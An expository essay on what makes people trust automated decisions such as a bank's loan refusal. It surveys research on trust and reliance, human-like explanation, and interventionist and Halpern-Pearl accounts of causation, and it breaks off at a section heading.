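# Causal explanation and human involvement as conditions for trust in automated decisions

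## Automated decisions and what it means to trust them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that an organisation makes wholly or largely from the output of a computer model. Banks decide on loans this way, hospitals on treatment, benefit offices on payments and employers on jobs. For example, a woman asks a bank for a loan of 10,000 euros. The bank enters her details into a statistical model that its analysts fitted to the records of past borrowers. The model gives her a score of 14%, which is the estimated chance that she will not repay. The bank's policy is to refuse everyone above 10%, so it refuses her. She asks why, and asks to speak to a person.

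Her two requests reflect a common view that people do not trust automated decisions unless someone can tell them what caused the decision and a human being was involved in it, and that they are right not to. This view conflates several distinct things. An applicant may trust a model that does not deserve it, or go along with one she does not trust, and a perfectly accurate account of her score may still leave out part of the reason she was refused.

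### From a score to a refusal

The bank's model starts from a table. Each row is a past borrower. The columns hold what the bank knew when it made the loan (income, debts, years in the job, missed payments), and the last column records whether the borrower repaid. In logistic regression, a common type of model, every column gets a weight, and a formula turns the weighted sum into a probability of default:

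p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here the x's are the applicant's details and the w's are the weights. Fitting the model means searching for the weights that bring the computed probabilities closest to what past borrowers did. Larger models replace the weighted sum with a much more complicated function, but the goal of fitting is the same.

The search picks up associations, meaning regularities of the form "borrowers with this feature defaulted more often". If borrowers who had recently moved house defaulted more than the rest, the column for recent moves gets a weight. Moving may strain people's finances, or people who lose their jobs may both move and default. If the table has no column for job loss, the weight is the same either way. The table also covers only people to whom the bank lent money, so the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a wrongly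 refused applicant never shows up in the records as an error.

The 14% is a prediction, and the bank needs a rule to turn it into a decision. That rule depends on what the bank stands to gain and lose. If the bank earns G on a repaid loan and loses L on a defaulted one, lending is profitable on average when p, the probability of default, is below G / (G + L). With a gain of 1,000 euros and a loss of 9,000, the cut-off is 10%, so the bank refuses her. If the gain rises to 2,000, perhaps because interest rates went up, the cut-off rises to about 18% and the same woman with the same score gets her loan. The refusal therefore depends on both her record and the bank's margins, and an explanation of the model covers only her record.

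### What the applicant and the loan officer need

The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. At some banks, a loan officer also sees the file and can approve or overturn the model's output. A person in that role is a reviewer, and some laws require one for certain decisions.

The applicant and the officer may both ask for an explanation, but they would use it differently. The applicant wants to know whether the bank got something wrong about her, whether she has grounds to contest the refusal, and what she could change before she applies again. The officer has many files and needs to find the ones the model got wrong. A warning that the bank has lent to very few people like this applicant would help the officer, who could then look harder at the file, but it would give the applicant little to act on.

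The loan officer and the applicant also run different risks. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) uses credit scoring as an example. The officer risks the applicant defaulting later. The applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves, or being charged a higher interest rate on it. The paper adds a condition for the applicant, which is that she must have a choice about whether to use the model. Someone whose only available bank scores everybody by computer has no such choice, and "trust" may not be the right word for her situation even if she applies without complaint.

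### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Most researchers in this area start from a definition of trust that comes from the study of workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. This expectation is based on the other party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity.

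The clause about control matters for the demand for human involvement. Mayer and colleagues point out that people can cooperate without trust. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, or because she has no alternative. A reviewer with the power to overturn a model could have the same effect as the manager. The applicant might accept the bank's procedure because an officer stands behind it, and so trust the bank or the officer more, but not the model's score.

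*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, applied the idea to machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. They group the grounds for it under performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Explanations belong mostly under process. On this account a good record is a ground for trust in its own right, so the theory gives no reason to assume that explanation is indispensable. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since Lee and See hold that trust guides people most where fully understanding the system is impractical.

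Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. A reviewer relies on a model when she follows its output, and a decision subject relies on it in a weaker sense when she submits to the procedure and accepts the result. Lee and See place several steps between trust and reliance. Beliefs shape trust, and trust shapes intentions, but workload, lack of time or confidence in one's own judgement may keep people from acting on those intentions, or lead them to rely on a model without trusting it.

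People can rely on a system that they rate poorly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned from feedback how an unhelpful AI assistant was doing. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Reliability is only part of trust, but it is hard to say that these participants trusted the assistant, even though their choices alone would have suggested that they did. This result was not typical of the study, in which ratings and behaviour mostly moved together.

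Whether a system deserves trust is a different question from whether anyone trusts it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and Jacovi and Miller define it relative to a particular commitment, which they call a contract. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. The bank's model might be good at ranking applicants by risk but bad at treating two ethnic groups alike, so any judgment of its trustworthiness has to specify the contract.

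They then define warranted trust as trust that the system's trustworthiness causes. The test is whether the trust would fall if someone made the model worse. Suppose a loan officer trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Well-funded teams tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so she may often trust models that deserve it. But if someone sabotaged the predictions and left the interface alone, she would trust the model as before, so her trust is unwarranted even when the model is good. Jacovi and Miller cite a similar real case, in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

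Lee and See also consider how much people trust a system relative to what it can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust and leads to misuse, while too little trust leads people to reject useful help. They also consider how much trust changes with capability, since a large change in capability may barely change a person's trust. In what follows, warranted trust means trust that is caused by the system's trustworthiness and matches it in degree.

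Lee and See recount how the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew trusted the system as much as before, even though the malfunction had changed what it could do. They did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

### How researchers measure trust

Because trust is an attitude, the natural way to measure it is to ask people. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. The most popular one has 12 items and was written more than twenty years ago for automation in general. Researchers now often replace "the system" with "the artificial intelligence" without checking whether the questionnaire still works. To test it, Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy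 and untrustworthy AI systems and rate the systems using the questionnaire. The original scoring, which treats the items as a single scale from distrust to trust, fitted the answers poorly, while separate scales for trust and distrust fitted acceptably.

That finding matters for more than scoring, because the sentence "people do not trust automated decisions" could describe either a lack of trust or distrust. An applicant who has never thought about her bank's model lacks trust in it, while one who believes the model is rigged against people from her neighbourhood distrusts it. The bank would have to do quite different things to win each of them over.

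The other approach is to watch what people do. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the measure is the switch rate: of the cases in which a participant's first answer differs from the AI's, the share in which the participant goes over to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), where XAI stands for explainable AI, describes the weight of advice, usually computed as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

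If someone values a house at 200,000 euros, sees a model's estimate of 300,000 and settles on 250,000, her weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

Researchers disagree about what these numbers measure. Scharowski and colleagues hold that a study that records only reliance has not measured trust. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experiments in economics, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under vulnerability and uncertainty, and counts advice-taking, delegation and willingness to pay among the usual proxies for it. Two studies can therefore report opposite results about "trust" without contradicting each other.

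The correlation between reported trust and following a system's advice can be positive across a whole study but negative within its groups. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI support, people who reported more trust followed the AI's recommendation more often, with a correlation of 0.425 across all participants. Within the groups, which saw different kinds of explanation or none, the correlation was negative: −0.35 in two groups and −0.17 in a third, where it could be due to chance. This reversal can arise when groups that trust more on average also follow more on average, while the more trusting people within each group follow somewhat less. In that case, the overall correlation is poor evidence that raising one person's trust would make them follow the system.

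Some of the gap between people's stated trust in AI and their reliance on it has ordinary causes. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI even though they trusted it little, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. The study attributes this to different influences on trust and reliance. Students had a low opinion of AI's knowledge, but AI did well on the social side, while social barriers kept them from human experts whom they trusted more. The methods used to measure trust are also flawed. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that people may not disclose their true feelings on a questionnaire, and that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

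Neither kind of measure shows by itself whether trust or reliance is deserved. Suppose the loan model is right about 90 files in 100 and an officer accepts its output on all 100. She is right about 90% of the time but has not caught a single error. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore separate reliance from appropriate reliance, which requires that people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. They found 22 studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance in ways that met their criteria. Twenty of those tested novices, so the results may not apply to loan officers.

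These behavioural measures are also limited because nearly all of them suit a person who receives advice and then makes the decision. The woman who was refused a loan does not make that decision. She can accept the refusal, appeal or try elsewhere, and her choice will depend heavily on whether she has other options.

### Two claims about trust

The common view about automated decisions includes the psychological claim that people don't trust them unless they get a causal explanation (roughly, one that cites a factor whose change would have changed the result) and a human takes part. It also includes the normative claim that people shouldn't trust them unless both conditions are met. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, people might readily trust an unexplained score when they shouldn't, or they might insist on explanations that give them no more reason to trust the decision.

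The psychological claim is about what raises and lowers trust, so the best evidence would come from experiments that randomly assign people to decisions with or without an explanation and with or without human involvement, and then measure their trust. If trust were low in every group except the one that got both, the claim would hold. If a good track record were enough to produce trust, or if an explanation produced it without human involvement, then "unless" would be too strong and the claim would have to be weakened to something like "these things often help". Experiments would also need to compare causal explanations with other kinds to show that the causal part matters.

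Most of the literature on public attitudes relies on surveys. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies, of which nearly 60% used surveys and 12.4% used survey experiments. Surveys are good at recording what people say they want, but a person can sincerely want a human to look at her file and still trust the result when none did. Biały and colleagues warn that using words like "trust" and "acceptance" loosely risks conflating normative aspirations with empirical findings. A survey majority in favour of human oversight could easily be misread in this way, as evidence that people's trust depends on that oversight.

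Testing the normative claim also requires varying the quality of the model. Jacovi and Miller propose measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. Doing this with and without explanations shows whether explanations help people tell good models from bad ones. If an explanation raised trust equally in a sound model and a broken one, that would support the psychological claim but count against the normative one. Human review needs a similar test of whether reviewers correct enough of the model's errors, without adding too many of their own, to make the combined system more trustworthy than the model alone.

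Such experiments can't test every part of the normative claim. The refused applicant may think the bank owes her reasons, and a person who will answer for them, however accurate its scores are. Irlenbusch cautions against treating every refusal of AI as irrational, since it may express principled resistance grounded in agency or dignity. Even if the applicant is right, it takes a further argument to show that reasons and an accountable person are conditions for trusting the decision. Providing them could instead be a separate duty, which a bank might breach even if its model deserved all the trust people placed in it.

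## What people expect of an explanation

An applicant who asks a bank why it refused her expects the kind of answer she is used to getting from people. Researchers who call for "human-like" explanations of automated decisions want to give her that kind of answer. An explanation is human-like in this sense if it has the structure and content of the explanations that people give one another. It does not have to come from a person or sound like one, so a printed letter could qualify. A chatty assistant's answer might not, because a conversational tone isn't enough.

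In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain events to each other. He criticises designers of explanation tools for mostly following their own intuitions, since experts on a model are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. He concludes that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, accept a few selected causes as an answer, treat explaining as a conversation and find causes more helpful than probabilities.

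### Contrast and selection

According to the research Miller reviews, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. He borrows two terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton: the event is the fact, and the alternative is the foil. People often leave the foil unspoken, and different foils need different answers. The refused applicant could mean any of these:

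- Why did you refuse me instead of lending me the money?
- Why did you refuse me when you lent to my colleague?
- Why did you refuse me this year when you lent to me two years ago?

Lipton's rule is to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil, the alternative it is contrasted with. Suppose the applicant and her colleague earn the same low salary, but she missed two payments last year and he missed none. The missed payments explain why the bank treated them differently. Her salary does not, even if it raised her risk score more, because his is the same. If she is instead comparing the decision with the loan she got two years ago, the best answer may be that the bank has since lowered its cut-off from 15% to 10%, which has nothing to do with her.

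Contrastive questions are often easier to answer than plain ones, since the explainer can ignore everything that the two cases share. But the bank has to guess the foil. Reading every question as "why a refusal rather than no refusal?" doesn't help, because Lipton shows that a full answer would have to list all the causes. Some philosophers also deny that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that curious people often ask about a plain fact and want the whole chain of causes, while surprised people ask contrastive questions.

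Even with a foil in place, there may be many causes to choose from. Miller mentions a story of a fatal car accident that is only a few paragraphs long but contains over 20 events and 30 causes. People who explain such an event pick one or two causes, and they favour those that are unusual, deliberate or recent. For example, they blame the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on faulty seals and ignore the oxygen in the atmosphere, which was also necessary but is present at every launch.

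Like the oxygen, the bank's 10% cut-off seems to be part of the background because it applies to every applicant. An explanation based on how people usually select causes will tend to leave it out.

Norms also affect which causes people select. In one experiment, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a cupboard that only assistants may use, and then no pens are left. Participants rated the professor's action as more than three times as strong a cause as the assistant's. Miller cites one interpretation that people in such cases use "cause" to mean something like "responsible". An applicant who asks what caused her refusal may also want to know who is to blame, which she can't learn from a list of the model's inputs.

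### Conversation and probabilities

The psychologist Denis Hilton describes explanation as a conversation in which one person closes a gap in what the other knows. Explainers should therefore follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative talk, which are to say what they believe, say as much as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant and be clear. People do seem to adapt their explanations to the listener. Participants in one experiment who explained why a man had committed an assault changed their explanation according to what they thought the listener already knew.

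Because listeners expect relevance, irrelevant details can mislead them. Tetlock and Boettger told participants how many hours a week a student studied and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme. The effect disappeared in a later experiment when the researchers said they had picked the facts at random. A bank that lists thirty factors in a letter may similarly obscure the two that mattered, and an applicant who sees her marital status on the list may well conclude that the bank held it against her.

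A conversation also lets the applicant reply. If she says that the bank recorded a missed payment by mistake, the bank has to defend its claim, and the explanation turns into an argument. A standard letter doesn't allow this exchange, which may be part of why she asks to speak to a person.

Probabilities do little to satisfy someone who wants to know why something happened. Miller imagines a student who asks why she got only 50% on an exam. Telling her that most students got about 50% won't satisfy her. Explaining why most students did badly would help, and explaining why she did would help more. The bank would make the same mistake if it told the applicant only that people who have recently moved house default more often.

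Whether a statistic explains anything depends on the question. Miller takes an example from Josephson and Josephson about a bag that contains only red balls. That fact explains why a person who reached into the bag took out a red ball, but not why a particular ball is red, since somebody may have painted it. Likewise, the association between moving house and defaulting helps to explain why the bank refused this applicant, because the bank's model used that association, but it doesn't explain why she would default.

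### Mechanism, purpose and reasons

People who ask "why?" may be looking for different kinds of cause. The philosopher Daniel Dennett separates "how come?" from "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and chemistry, not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because their designers needed them to roll. Dennett also describes three stances people take towards an object, treating it as a physical thing, as something with a design, or as an agent with beliefs and desires.

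The refused loan can be explained from all three stances. Someone could describe the currents in the bank's computer, but applicants would not find that useful. Someone who treats the model as a designed thing could cite its mechanism (the missed payments raised the score to 14%, which is above the cut-off) or its purpose (the bank uses the score to avoid loans that lose money on average). Someone who treats it as an agent could say that the model thinks the applicant is a bad risk and wants to protect the bank.

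The last of these draws on how people explain each other's behaviour. The psychologist Bertram Malle, whose account Miller considers the most complete, argues that people first decide whether a behaviour was intentional. They explain unintentional behaviour, such as a fall, only by its causes. For intentional behaviour, they usually give reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires the person acted on. They may also mention the background to those reasons, such as personality or culture, or say what enabled the person to succeed.

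Suppose a loan officer refuses an application herself. Her reason might be that she believes the applicant's employer is about to close and she wants to avoid a default. The background might be that she trained at a cautious bank, and her authority to refuse enabled her to act. A logistic regression has a mechanism, and the bank gives it a purpose, but it has no belief about the employer and no wish to avoid anything. Miller thinks that parts of Malle's scheme still apply to machines. For example, if a planning program always chooses the cheapest plan, that tendency plays much the same role in an explanation as a personality trait.

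### How people explain a driving decision

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports two linked studies of which kinds of explanation people give and prefer for a machine's behaviour. The researchers made 14 short animated videos of traffic seen from above, each with one blue car whose behaviour needed explaining. In one, the car turns right and stops for pedestrians at a crossing.

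In the first study, 54 people in the United States each watched seven of the videos and wrote four texts about each. One text described what the car did. The other three were meant to be purposive (why the car took these actions rather than others to reach its goal), mechanistic (how the scene influenced the car) and counterfactual (what changes to the scene would have made the car act differently). Half of the writers read throughout that the blue car was self-driving, while the other half read only that it was a car.

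In the second study, 382 other people rated 986 of these texts, excluding the plain descriptions. They rated on five-point scales whether each explanation was satisfying, complete and detailed enough, and the average of the three ratings served as a quality score. Mechanistic and purposive explanations scored slightly but reliably higher than counterfactual ones, with regression coefficients of 0.10 and 0.09. Scores varied far more among explanations of the same kind. For example, the published purposive explanations for the car at the crossing scored from 2.06 to 4.8. The kind of explanation had an even weaker effect on trust, which raters reported on a single item.

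The researchers put more weight on the finding that the best predictor of an explanation's quality score was how far raters thought it addressed the car's goals, desires or intentions. This held even among texts that had not been written to be purposive. Since the same people gave both scores, some of this link may reflect raters who liked an explanation and marked it up on everything. The writers provided stronger evidence that thinking about purposes comes easily. When asked only to describe the car's actions, they used purposive phrases such as "wait to" or "in order to" in 38% of their descriptions.

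The low scores for counterfactual explanations give little reason to doubt Miller's claim about contrast. Writers of these explanations were asked to invent a different scene, which is not quite the same as being asked to explain. Writers of purposive explanations were asked why the car took these actions over others, so their instruction already contained a foil.

It may also have little bearing on loans. Gyevnar and colleagues cite an experiment by Celar and Byrne with a program that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. People found a counterfactual explanation ("if the person had drunk 3 units") more satisfying than a causal one ("drinking 5 units caused" the result). Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people treat a complex system like a self-driving car as an agent, and so want to hear about its goals, while counterfactuals work well for simple rules. A loan model with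 a cut-off looks more like the alcohol program than the car.

Explanations written about a self-driving car and those written about just a car showed no detectable difference in their ratings for quality or for how much they addressed goals. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people are willing to ascribe beliefs and intentions to a self-driving car. But only the writers saw different labels, while the rating questions referred to a self-driving car for everyone. The experiment therefore shows that people write similar explanations for both, but it doesn't show whether they would judge an explanation of a human driver by the same standards.

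### From explaining people to explaining machines

The case for human-like explanations of automated decisions comes down to four claims:

1. People explain each other's behaviour by citing selected causes and reasons.
2. They apply the same framework to machines.
3. They therefore find such explanations more satisfying and learn more from them.
4. So organisations must explain automated decisions in this way.

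Plenty of evidence supports the claim about how people explain each other's behaviour, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. On Malle's account, people give reasons only for intentional behaviour. If a model's score is more like something unintentional, such as a fall, than a choice, then people would ordinarily explain it with a mechanism rather than reasons.

People can talk about machines as agents, but they can also ascribe a purpose to something that has none. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, viewers watched a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen and described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Gyevnar and colleagues accept that someone who says "the car doesn't want to start" may not think the car has a mind. They also warn that after an accident, a company could describe its car as if it were a person to draw attention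 away from the car's designers.

This objection applies only to explanations that ascribe purposes to the wrong thing. "The model wanted to protect the bank" is false, since the model is only a formula. "We refuse everyone above 10% because we would lose money on them on average" also gives a purpose, but it can be true. It also identifies someone who can answer for the policy. Gyevnar and colleagues similarly suggest that people refused credit may be entitled to hear about the bank's monetary goals as well as the model's inputs.

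People can be satisfied with an explanation without learning from it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and helicopters on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings were high at first, but fell after participants tried to write out step by step how each device worked. They fell again after a test question, such as how to pick the lock. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It is strong for devices and natural processes, but people don't usually show it for facts or stories.

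Researchers have since found the same illusion in people using a system that predicts loan defaults. An applicant who calls an explanation clear and satisfying may therefore still be unable to say what the model would do with a slightly different application. In a 2023 study by Warren and colleagues, which used an alcohol program like the one above, participants were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, but both kinds improved their predictions of the program's decisions equally.

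People also overrate how well they understand human decisions. In a 2021 study by Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, people who tried to explain how a doctor recognises a suspicious skin blemish realised they understood it less well than they had thought. People may feel that they can understand human decisions but not automated ones partly because they have never had to explain how humans make them.

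Even if satisfaction is what matters, studies disagree about what produces it. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, note that contrastive explanations improved people's decisions in one task but failed to calibrate their trust in the system in another. In their own survey experiment, 698 people in the United States each read one of six scenarios and ranked six explanations. The explanations for one scenario, a refused loan, were roughly as follows.

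| Kind of explanation | Compared with | What the applicant reads |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | All the factors, including her credit score, savings, rent and lack of a job |
| Counterfactual | Herself in other circumstances | With a job paying over $40,000, she could have had the loan |
| Contrast with another person | An approved customer | That customer had a job and earned $32,500 more |
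| Contrast over time | Herself two years ago | She had a job then and got a loan |
| Similar case, brief | Another refused customer | That customer had a credit score 150 points lower |
| Similar case, full | Another refused customer | That customer also had no job, and matched her in most other respects |

Contrastive explanations were not the most preferred or the easiest to understand overall. Preferences varied with the scenario, the person and the mental effort an explanation required. In written comments, 524 participants mentioned general qualities such as being brief or informative, while only 77 mentioned a preferred type of comparison. The design can't fully separate the effect of contrast from that of length, since all the contrastive explanations were short and the complete explanation was long. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people innately prefer contrast.

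Miller's own survey includes evidence against always giving just a few causes. Kulesza and colleagues varied the explanations of a music service's song recommendations. Explanations that were accurate but left causes out were the least popular and led to the most requests for clarification. Participants understood the system best when the explanations were accurate and complete, although these took more effort to read.

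The evidence supports advice to designers, such as finding out which alternative outcome the applicant has in mind and not burying the answer in detail. It doesn't show that every explanation must take this form. A loan officer looking for the model's errors may need a full list of inputs that would confuse an applicant.

Copying human explanation too closely is also risky, because people explain things to persuade as well as to inform. Miller points out that if the goal is to generate trust, a less likely explanation that convinces the listener may serve better than the true cause. A bank could then send a refused applicant a short, relevant and contrastive explanation that satisfied her completely but cited something that played no part in the refusal.

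## What makes an explanation causal

A bank could satisfy a refused applicant by citing a factor that played no part in the refusal, so she needs a way to tell whether a factor did play a part. To find out, philosophers and computer scientists usually ask what would have happened if someone had changed that factor.

### Explaining what would change the outcome

The philosopher James Woodward holds that a causal explanation must answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question" by showing how changing the factors it cites would change the outcome. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) starts from this account. For example, "we refused you because you missed two payments" tells a loan applicant that the bank would have lent to her if she had missed none. A fuller explanation would also tell her what would have happened if she had missed only one.

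*Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) distinguishes counterfactual explanations from contrastive ones, though researchers often equate them. An explanation is contrastive because of the question it answers (why this rather than that?), whereas a counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if something changed.

Not every change is a fair test. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether moving house causes people to default, and a city is about to demolish some blocks of flats and rehouse the tenants. The demolition counts as an intervention, meaning that it sets a variable from outside, only if it meets four conditions that Woodward set out. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists them in general terms, and for the tenants they come to this:

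- The demolition alone determines who moves, so nobody in the study moves because they lost their job.
- It affects repayment only through the move. If the city also paid each household 5,000 euros, the money might prevent some defaults.
- Nothing that led to the demolition affects repayment by another route. If the city chose the blocks next to a factory that was closing, the closure could cause defaults whether or not anyone moved.
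- It leaves the other causes of default, such as interest rates, as they were.

Choosing the blocks by lottery would go a long way towards meeting these conditions, which is why researchers trust randomised trials.

Critics object that this definition is circular, because setting a variable already means causing it to have a value. The encyclopedia entry accepts that interventionism can't reduce causation to something non-causal. But the researcher only has to know how the tenants came to move and what else the demolition affected. She doesn't have to know in advance whether moving causes default, which is what she wants to find out. Critics also object that the moon causes the tides even though nobody can move it. Interventionists reply that an intervention is any process that meets the conditions, whether or not a human carries it out.

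The interventionist account also treats omissions as causes. If a lender forgot to record a payment, and recording it would have got the applicant her loan, then the omission caused the refusal. Some rival theories deny this because they require a cause to transfer energy, or something similar, to its effect. The interventionist answer is much more useful to an applicant with an incomplete file.

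### A causal model with three variables

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that state how each variable depends on its direct causes. For example, a model of a borrower could have three variables for whether she lost her job (J), moved house (H) and defaulted (D). Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

J = U₁
H = f(J, U₂)
D = g(J, U₃)

The U's stand for everything outside the model, such as illness or a new partner, and in this example they are independent of each other. In each equation, the right-hand side determines the left, but not the reverse. Losing a job affects both moving and defaulting. Moving doesn't appear in the equation for D, so it has no effect on default. Here are 1,000 imaginary borrowers who fit this model.

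| Borrowers | Number | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Lost job, moved | 100 | 24 |
| Lost job, stayed | 100 | 24 |
| Kept job, moved | 100 | 4 |
| Kept job, stayed | 700 | 28 |

Of the 200 people who moved, 28 defaulted, which is 14%. To find out what would happen if everyone moved, we replace the equation for H with H = 1 and leave the other equations alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this operation as do(H = 1). It doesn't cost anyone a job, so there are still 200 borrowers who lost theirs, of whom 48 default, and 800 who kept theirs, of whom 32 default. That makes 80 out of 1,000:

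P(D = 1 | H = 1) = 14%
P(D = 1 | do(H = 1)) = 8%

The figures differ because half of the people who chose to move had lost their jobs, compared with a fifth of all borrowers. A move is therefore evidence that a borrower lost her job if she chose to move, but not if someone made her move.

Without the job column, the bank's records would show only that 14% of those who moved defaulted and 6.5% of those who stayed did. A different causal model, in which moving strains people's finances and raises their risk from 6.5% to 14%, fits these records equally well. But it implies that if everyone moved, 14% would default instead of 8%. The encyclopedia entry notes that, in general, two systems of equations can imply the same observed correlations but different effects of interventions. The bank can predict defaults without knowing which model is right, but it would need to know that to explain them.

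### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. For these borrowers, they could be:

- Association: how often do borrowers who have moved default?
- Intervention: how often would borrowers default if the city moved all of them?
- Counterfactual: this borrower lost her job and defaulted, so would she have repaid if she had kept it?

Beckers points out that developers optimise standard machine-learning models only for the level of association. The question about association can be answered directly from the bank's records (14%), but the question about intervention also needs the causal model (8%).

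Even a correct answer about interventions may not settle the counterfactual. Of every 100 borrowers who lose their jobs, 24 default. If all 100 had kept their jobs, 4 would have defaulted. Those 4 might all be among the 24, or none of them might be. So the chance that this borrower would have defaulted even if she had kept her job is between 0 and about 17% (4 in 24). To narrow this range, the bank would need to know more about the function g and her own circumstances, U₃.

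A counterfactual also depends on what else is assumed to change. In an example that Beckers adapts, a bank lends if income plus five times savings is more than 225,000. An applicant who earns 75,000 and has savings of 25,000 falls short. If her savings stayed the same, she would need to earn just over 100,000. But in the example people save 30% of any extra income, so just over 85,000 would be enough. Both statements are true, but if the bank gives her only the lower figure and she spends the extra savings, it will refuse her again. Beckers therefore wants explanations to specify which factors must be left alone for the explanation to hold.

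### When either of two reasons is enough

Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has a low income or a past default, and an applicant has both. Lawyers often use the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have happened without a given factor. This applicant would have been refused for her default even with a higher income, and for her income even without the default. Under the test, neither factor caused the refusal, even though they were the only grounds for it.

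Joseph Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that deals with such cases, and updated it in 2005. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, illustrate it with two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where either match would burn the whole forest down. Their definition allows us to test one factor in imagined circumstances where other factors are different. Applied to the applicant, it works like this:

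1. She has a low income and the bank refused her, so both the proposed cause and the effect occurred.
2. Imagine that she had no past default. With a higher income she would then have got the loan, and with her actual income she would not.
3. The proposed cause contains nothing superfluous. "Low income and brown hair" would fail here.

By this reasoning, her low income and her past default are both causes of the refusal. The second step also includes a safeguard to stop the imagined circumstances from creating a connection that wasn't there, which the 2005 update tightened.

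*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) changed the second step so that we may hold other factors fixed only at their actual values. Since the applicant has a past default, we can't suppose otherwise when we test her income. Neither factor is now a cause by itself. Each is part of a cause made up of both, because changing both would have got her the loan.

This change lets the definition distinguish between two policies, and the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding what to do next. If the bank refused only people who had both problems, fixing either one would have got the applicant her loan, and each problem would be a cause under every version of the definition. The 2001 definition gives the same answer under both policies, but the 2015 definition does not.

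Some of the disagreement is about how to use the word "cause". *Causal Models* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents an analysis, based closely on Halpern's later work, that counts every member of the smallest set that has to change as a cause. Under that definition, low income and the past default are both causes again. Andreas and Guenther (2022) also count each of two sufficient events as a cause, but their test is whether the event produces the effect in a model that starts with no information about what happened.

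The answer can also depend on how the bank's software works. Suppose the program checks income first and stops as soon as an applicant fails. Then only the low income caused the refusal, because the program never reached the past default. This follows Halpern's reasoning about a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. Her throw is a cause of the bottle breaking and Billy's isn't, even though his rock would have broken it a moment later. If the program instead checks everything and records whether it refused someone for income alone, default alone or both, each factor is a full cause even on the 2015 definition.

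Halpern and Pearl accept that causal claims depend on the model used, and think people should argue about which model better represents the situation. No definition of causation so far matches intuition in every case. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) supplements the model's equations with information about what is normal. This fits the evidence that people prefer to cite unusual causes.

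The bank should tell the applicant that her income was too low, that she has a past default, and that either was enough for a refusal. She would have got the loan only if both facts had been different, whichever definition is right and whatever order the program runs its checks in, so she doesn't need the bank to settle those questions.

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, set a lower standard for explanation. If two arsonists each drop a match, and either match would have burned the forest down, naming one arsonist counts as an explanation of the fire. By that standard, a bank with two reasons to refuse an applicant, each sufficient on its own, could mention only her income. She might then spend two years getting a better-paid job and be refused again for the other reason.

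Halpern and Pearl, like Hilton, hold that an explanation supplies something the listener doesn't know, and they allow this to be a causal connection rather than a fact. The applicant presumably knows her income and her past default, so the missing information is the bank's rule.

### Three questions in one request

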